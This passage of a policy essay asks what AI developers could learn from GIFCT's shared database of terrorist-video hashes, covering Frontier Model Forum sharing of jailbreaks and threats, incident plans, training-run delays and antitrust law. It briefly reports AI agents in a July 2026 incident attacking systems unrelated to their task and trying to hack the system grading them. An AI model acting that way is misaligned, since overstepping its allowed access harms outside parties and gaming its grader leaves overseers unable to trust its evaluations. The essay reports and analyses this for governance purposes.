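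The case does show that membership cannot make up for a company that has stopped enforcing its own rules. X had access to the hashes for years while unedited copies of the Christchurch video stayed on its service.

### The case that sharing helps

Members praise the pool. In GIFCT's report for 2025, Discord's head of trust and safety, Jud Hoffman, wrote that sharing signals with other companies "accelerates our collective ability to identify and disrupt violent extremism". Twitch's Kristen Murdock credited GIFCT with helping members respond quickly and confidently, and YouTube's Leslie Miller said its resources provided tangible value. Nobody outside the companies is better placed to judge, but GIFCT chose the statements for its own annual report, and none of them includes a number.

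The more persuasive argument that pooling has some effect rests on two results. Squire found that most of the videos posted in the days after each attack were direct copies or nearly so, and accuracy tests show that perceptual hashes reliably catch such copies. A member that checks uploads against a competitor's perceptual hash should therefore stop a large share of early copies, including many that it would otherwise have had to find itself.

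GIFCT's defenders also have a fair point that, as New Public observed, it is hard to boast about people not seeing something. Reporters can find the copies that survive but not the uploads that a filter blocked, so news coverage after an attack will usually make the system look worse than it is.

On this evidence, pooling very probably reduces the number of simple copies on services that use it fully, and helps small services most. It could have much less effect on how many people in total watch an attacker's video, because one popular host outside the pool is enough to spread the footage widely.

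### How someone could find out

None of this evidence includes a comparison with what would have happened without the database. Nobody can observe that directly for the weekend of the Buffalo attack, but members could produce much better estimates from records that their systems should be able to keep.

Member companies could begin by recording whose hash produced each match. Suppose a company blocks 10,000 uploads of an attack video. Its own hashes match 9,000 of them, and the other 1,000 match only hashes from other members. The number blocked because of the pool would include the 1,000, plus any of the 9,000 that the company blocked with a competitor's hash before it had made its own. If the company took two hours to find and hash the video itself, most of the benefit could come from those first two hours. This number would be an upper limit on the pool's effect, since users or classifiers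 would have caught some of the copies later.

Members could also measure the time from the first hash of a video to the removal of each copy on their service, and how many people watched that copy in between. GIFCT could publish each service's results without revealing anything about users. A long delay at one company would show that it was not using the hashes, or that its reviewers were overwhelmed.

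Researchers would have to measure services outside GIFCT without those services' internal records. They could search both members and non-members for copies of the same reference videos, every hour for the first two days and then daily for a month, and record when each copy appeared, when it disappeared and how many views it had. A tool like the one Squire used could do much of this. It would miss copies that a filter blocked at upload, but the members' own records would cover those.

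Comparing the two groups directly could still mislead, because when one service blocks a video, some of the video's audience moves to another. The invented figures below show how.

| | Views on members | Views elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pool | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| With the pool | 60,000 | 130,000 | 190,000 |

Pooling prevented 10,000 views, but a researcher who saw only the second row might conclude that it had prevented 70,000, the difference between members and everyone else. Researchers therefore need to track total views and count the links on members' services that lead to copies elsewhere.

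Changes in membership offer another way to estimate the effect. If TikTok connects to the database, for example, researchers could compare how its removal times change with how they change at similar services whose access stays the same:

effect = (TikTok after − TikTok before) − (others after − others before)

If TikTok's median time fell from ten hours to four while the others' fell from nine to seven, the estimated effect would be a reduction of four hours. Subtracting the others' change removes whatever affected everyone, such as a new law or a quieter year, but not changes at TikTok alone, such as hiring more moderators that month. Regulatory pressure on a single platform can also distort the estimate. BitChute, one of the sites that carried the Buffalo footage, improved its safety measures after pressure from the British regulator (Ofcom, 2023), so it would be wrong to credit that improvement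 to industry cooperation.

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. GIFCT could hold back a random selection of new propaganda hashes for a day and compare the spread of those items with that of the rest. That would mean knowingly leaving terrorist material online, so companies would have good reason to refuse, and nobody should try it with footage of a killing. The other methods avoid this problem, and at the current rate of activations, researchers would have enough cases to compare within a few years.

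The companies have had years to publish match rates voluntarily, and a regulator may require them to before they do. The Australian notices already required companies to name the matching tools used on each part of their services, and when Telegram missed the deadline, eSafety issued it an infringement notice for A$957,780. In a future notice, eSafety could ask how many matches came from another company's hash.

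## Judging what AI developers could copy

Several companies that build the most advanced AI models already belong to GIFCT. Google, Microsoft and Meta helped found it, and Amazon is a member. All four signed the Christchurch Call in 2019 as operators of online platforms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and runs no social network, joined GIFCT in 2025. At the end of that year, GIFCT counted five members that offered AI services. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not on GIFCT's membership list in September 2026.

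At the end of 2025, GIFCT listed 23 services that were connected to the shared database or in the process of connecting, and Anthropic was not among them. GIFCT said these services deal mainly with content their users post, whereas most of what people send a chatbot is private text, so Anthropic may have little to check against the database. It can still receive alerts and research.

Chatbots do accept pictures, however, and the Australian regulator found that Google was not checking uploads to Gemini against hashes of terrorist content. AI developers could copy the platforms most directly by running this check. It would be fairly cheap, but it would do nothing about the dangers that worry developers most, such as models that help people make biological weapons or models that disobey their instructions.

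### What the leading developers share now

The nearest equivalent of GIFCT for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and five of the six members also take part in GIFCT. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, was one of the academics who advised GIFCT on its taxonomy in 2021.

In March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes them:

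- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model or tamper with it
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn through it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents.

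There is little public evidence of what members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared. The Forum's progress update from early 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it did not describe those improvements or say how many items members had exchanged. GIFCT at least publishes the number of hashes in its database.

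The best-documented use of the Forum protects the companies' own business. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using it to share information about Chinese competitors that were collecting answers from the three companies' models to train rival models, a practice called distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, welcomed the effort as a strong first step but thought it would need more explicit government oversight to go further. The case shows that the channel works when sharing benefits the companies, but not that they would share something that would lose them customers.

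On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. They also brought forward their own systems' move to newer encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. On 2 December, eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft had backed the government's call for other organisations to make the same change, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

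Two fierce rivals can therefore agree on how to announce something sensitive. The statement is weaker evidence that they share technical findings, because they described separate discoveries and didn't mention showing each other their work. Both went to the government, which may have been the only party to see both sets of results.

### Five questions about each kind of cooperation

In its May brief, the Forum drew lessons from aviation, nuclear energy and cybersecurity but did not mention GIFCT. Any lesson from GIFCT therefore has to come from comparing what its members do with what AI developers would have to do. The table uses five questions to compare GIFCT's sharing of terrorist videos with four things AI developers could do together.

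| | Something to fingerprint? | Can a rival check? | Cost of taking part | Does one firm's failure hurt others? | A firm that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist videos (GIFCT) | Yes | Yes, when a copy appears | Low after set-up | Probably | Loses hashes and alerts |
| Signs of misuse | Sometimes | Partly, from its own records | Low, but with privacy risks | Yes, if users move on | Loses warnings |
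| Flaws in models | Sometimes | Yes, by testing its own model | Moderate | Yes, if the flaw is common | Loses warnings |
| Joint incident protocol | Sometimes | Partly | Low until a firm has to admit a mistake | Yes | Loses alerts |
| Delaying a training run | No | Only with inside access | Very high | Yes | May gain a lead |

### Warning rivals about dangerous users

Suppose a user asks Claude for help making a nerve agent. Anthropic closes the account, and the user tries ChatGPT instead. Anthropic could warn OpenAI, but it would have to decide what to send.

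A hash of the request would be nearly useless, because the user can ask for the same thing in different words. Software can compare the meaning of two requests instead, but a threshold loose enough to catch most rewordings would also flag innocent questions from chemistry students. GIFCT's members face the same problem when matching pictures, but it is harder to solve for requests.

An email address or a payment card is much easier to match, but it identifies a person, which a GIFCT hash does not. If a GIFCT member adds a wrong hash, other platforms may block a harmless picture, whereas a person wrongly added to a list shared by AI developers could lose access to every leading AI service without learning why. GIFCT has not found a reliable way to pass a successful appeal from one company to the next, so AI developers would need to build one before they shared names.

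Distillation is an easier case because it takes a very large number of requests, often from networks of accounts, so a company that receives a warning can look for the same pattern in its own records before it acts. Developers could start with organised misuse of this kind and with hacking groups, where the evidence is strongest and ordinary users are least likely to be affected.

### Telling rivals about flaws in models

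A jailbreak is easy to check. If Google's staff find a prompt that gets their model to give instructions for a weapon, they can send it to OpenAI, whose engineers can try it on their own models within minutes. OpenAI does not have to trust Google's judgement, whereas a small GIFCT member with no Arabic speaker may have to trust the company that labelled an Arabic video.

Rivals have also tested each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI evaluated Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 while Anthropic evaluated four OpenAI models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse. A company gains nothing commercially by ranking a competitor's product above its own, so the finding about o3 makes the exercise more credible.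 But all of these models were already on sale, and letting a rival test one still in development would be a much bigger step.

Someone who stole a collection of jailbreaks could use them directly, whereas a stolen list of GIFCT's hashes would be of limited use to a terrorist. The Forum therefore has good reason to add members more slowly than GIFCT, which benefits from growth because terrorists use so many services. The Forum's plan to try sharing with non-members starts with other frontier AI companies.

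The cryptographic weaknesses are an extreme example. If an attack recovers a secret key in a few hours, anyone with the code can run it to confirm that it works, but experts may need weeks to check a claim that an attack is somewhat faster than the best known method. In both cases, showing the evidence to more people increases the danger, and a single company cannot fix the problem because everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to replace it. Governments are a more natural choice than an industry group to coordinate that kind of work.

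Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest of the Forum's three categories to share information about. If a company tells rivals that its unreleased model has become much better at hacking, it also reveals how good its next product is and that its training methods work. The Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, but its examples included no new capabilities, only vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and protocols.

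### A joint plan for incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

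A procedure like GIFCT's might have helped in a case like this. OpenAI would alert a joint body, whose members would decide whether to activate the plan. Each developer would then search its records for similar behaviour and perhaps suspend similar tests. The companies would exchange attack methods and the addresses of affected systems, instead of the hashes that GIFCT's members exchange. The joint body would notify Hugging Face and the government, and everyone would meet afterwards to discuss what to change.

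The Forum has not described a plan of this kind. In its May brief, it wrote that the affected developer's teams mainly lead the response, possibly with help from outside lawyers, technical consultants and government agencies. It did not list competitors among those who might help. This is the clearest gap that GIFCT's experience could help fill, and GIFCT's small crisis-response budget suggests that filling it need not cost much.

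The incentives are different, however. Facebook was warning its rivals about someone else's crime when it told them about the Christchurch video, whereas OpenAI would have been reporting its own failure and risking lawsuits and new regulation. An AI developer therefore has a reason to wait until it is certain, even though an alert would be most useful before then.

The Forum fears that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange also legally obliges them to report. That is plausible, but a company could use a private exchange to appear cooperative while regulators knew nothing. One solution would be to keep early warnings voluntary and make reports of serious incidents compulsory, with separate definitions for each. The Forum's own brief supports that division.

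One developer's failure does seem to affect the others, as the theory of a common reputation predicts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Hugging Face breach and similar cases had led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI, not just on OpenAI. Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident "had happened to them", and acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic. But he was also arguing for industry-wide rules, and nobody has measured how much one AI developer's failure reduces its competitors' value, as Barnett and King did for the chemical industry.

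### Delaying a training run

Developers discussed a much more demanding form of cooperation throughout 2026. In an essay that spring or early summer, Anthropic's research institute said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He stressed that limiting the rate of progress did not mean halting training.

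Other leaders responded within a day. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

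In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's offer to pause if others did.

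GIFCT offers little help here, because delaying a training run reverses the incentives. The invented figures below show what one developer gains or loses, in billions of dollars, when it and a rival each decide whether to delay. They include profits and the value the developer places on a lower risk of disaster.

| | Rival delays | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | +3 | −10 |
| Company carries on | +8 | 0 |

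Each company gets 3 from a joint delay and 0 from a race, so both prefer the delay. But each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. By contrast, a company can benefit from adding a hash to GIFCT's database even if its rivals add none.

A penalty could change the decision. Suppose a company that breaks the agreement loses 20 if someone catches it, and the chance of that is p. Carrying on while the rival delays is then worth

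8 − 20p

which is less than 3 only if p is above one in four. The agreement therefore needs a real penalty and a good chance of detection, and GIFCT has shown little sign of having either. X stopped paying its share and kept its board seat for some time. A developer that left an agreement to delay could do much better than X did, because it would gain a lead while the others waited.

Detection is difficult because a training run leaves nothing for outsiders to fingerprint. Embedded evaluators are the most promising solution because they could see whether a company was training a model in breach of its promise. They would need access to every company that mattered, including those in China, and the right to tell the other companies what they found.

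Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down alone. Amodei's explanation is that responsible behaviour attracts staff, and that rivals copy it when they start to lose recruits. That may well be true of practices that demand little of a company. But six weeks is a short delay, and he based his explanation on his own experience, without figures. It would be risky to assume that the same pressure could hold several companies to a year-long delay.

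Karpf made a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on progress could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. GIFCT had a similar but smaller conflict of interest when Facebook and YouTube had a say in TikTok's application, which concerned only membership.

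### What antitrust law allows

Sharing safety information and agreeing to slow down carry very different legal risks. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons.

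Courts usually judge exchanges of information between competitors under antitrust law's rule of reason. They mainly worry that companies will learn enough about one another's prices or plans to stop competing. Sharing a jailbreak reveals little about either, but sharing the abilities or release date of an unreleased model could reveal a lot. The Forum's narrow categories of information and permitted uses are therefore a legal precaution as well as a practical one. GIFCT has some legal protection because each member decides for itself what to remove, and none agrees to offer its customers less.

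The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, proposed a similar distinction in a 2026 comment to US antitrust agencies. It argued that the agencies should judge a collaboration mainly by whether it is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Sharing details of a jailbreak easily passes that test, but jointly delaying releases may not, because it deliberately restricts output.

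Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examined the legal risk in detail. He used a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

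- If each company decides alone, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still links the companies' output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court could treat it as illegal per se.

In the game above, the companies need verification and a penalty to make a pause work. Both would also add legal risk, because they would help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement.

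Good intentions may not protect AI developers from antitrust law. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thought a court might be more generous about AI, where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the agreement. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

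Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver that would let rivals hold safety talks. Constantin noted that the European Union could not grant one in the same way, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. A waiver for talks also might not cover any agreement they produced.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Forum's history partly supports this view, since six competitors have shared safety information since 2025 without one. But legal uncertainty did delay them, as they needed about a year of work with lawyers before they started. Sharing information would probably require only clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies, which opened an inquiry into collaborations between competitors in February 2026.

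A joint delay needs more than guidance. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at defined danger levels, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Such a law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, at least within the country that passed it.

### Two older precedents

GIFCT took its basic method from the fight against child sexual abuse material, where companies and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children were already sharing hashes. That older system has been more successful, and it has several advantages over GIFCT's. The images are illegal almost everywhere, whatever the context, so companies rarely have to argue about definitions. US law requires online services to report such material when they find it, though not to search for it. The center can also lawfully hold the images, so it can check a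 hash against the original, which GIFCT cannot do.

Few AI risks are that clear. A question about a toxin may come from a poisoner, a novelist or a nurse, so AI developers face the kind of dispute that GIFCT's members have over glorification and news reporting. GIFCT is a better guide than the child protection system to arguments over what counts as dangerous. The child protection system is the better model for AI-generated abuse images, where developers can use the same hashes and reporting channels as everyone else.

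The exchange of cyber-threat information is a stronger alternative model for AI developers. Since the late 1990s, banks and other companies have warned one another about attackers' server addresses, malicious files and break-in methods. A recipient can search its own records for the same traces, so it does not have to take a competitor's word. Security researchers also commonly tell a software maker about a flaw privately and give it time to fix it, often 90 days, before they publish. Both practices closely resemble what AI developers do with jailbreaks and attempts to steal models.

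Security companies have also done more than GIFCT to deal with free riders. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which competing firms founded in 2014, requires members to contribute threat information, whereas GIFCT does not require members to add hashes.

Cybersecurity also has a legal advantage. In 2015 Congress exempted exchanges of cyber-threat information from antitrust law, and a March 2026 Lawfare article suggested using that exemption as a template for AI safety. The template would work well for stolen passwords and hacking methods, but it would need careful rewriting to cover a report that an unreleased model can design a pathogen, because that information is also commercially valuable.

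### Is GIFCT the closest precedent?

The way GIFCT's members built and ran it matches AI developers' situation more closely than either of the older precedents does. A handful of dominant companies, several of which now also lead in AI, started sharing though no law required it. After a public disaster, they added a crisis procedure, outside advisers and paid staff. They also argued about free riders, Chinese ownership and the founders' power, and the Forum is likely to face all three problems if it grows. GIFCT is also the most useful precedent for a joint incident plan, because its members have activated theirs dozens of times and published much of what happened.

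Cyber-threat exchange is a closer match for flaws in models and for most signs of misuse, so GIFCT is at best the closest precedent for part of what AI developers might do. None of the three is a precedent for delaying a training run. The strongest argument against GIFCT as a precedent is cost. Its founders spent a few million dollars a year to remove videos they didn't want on their services anyway, while a developer that delays a model gives up revenue from a product its customers want.
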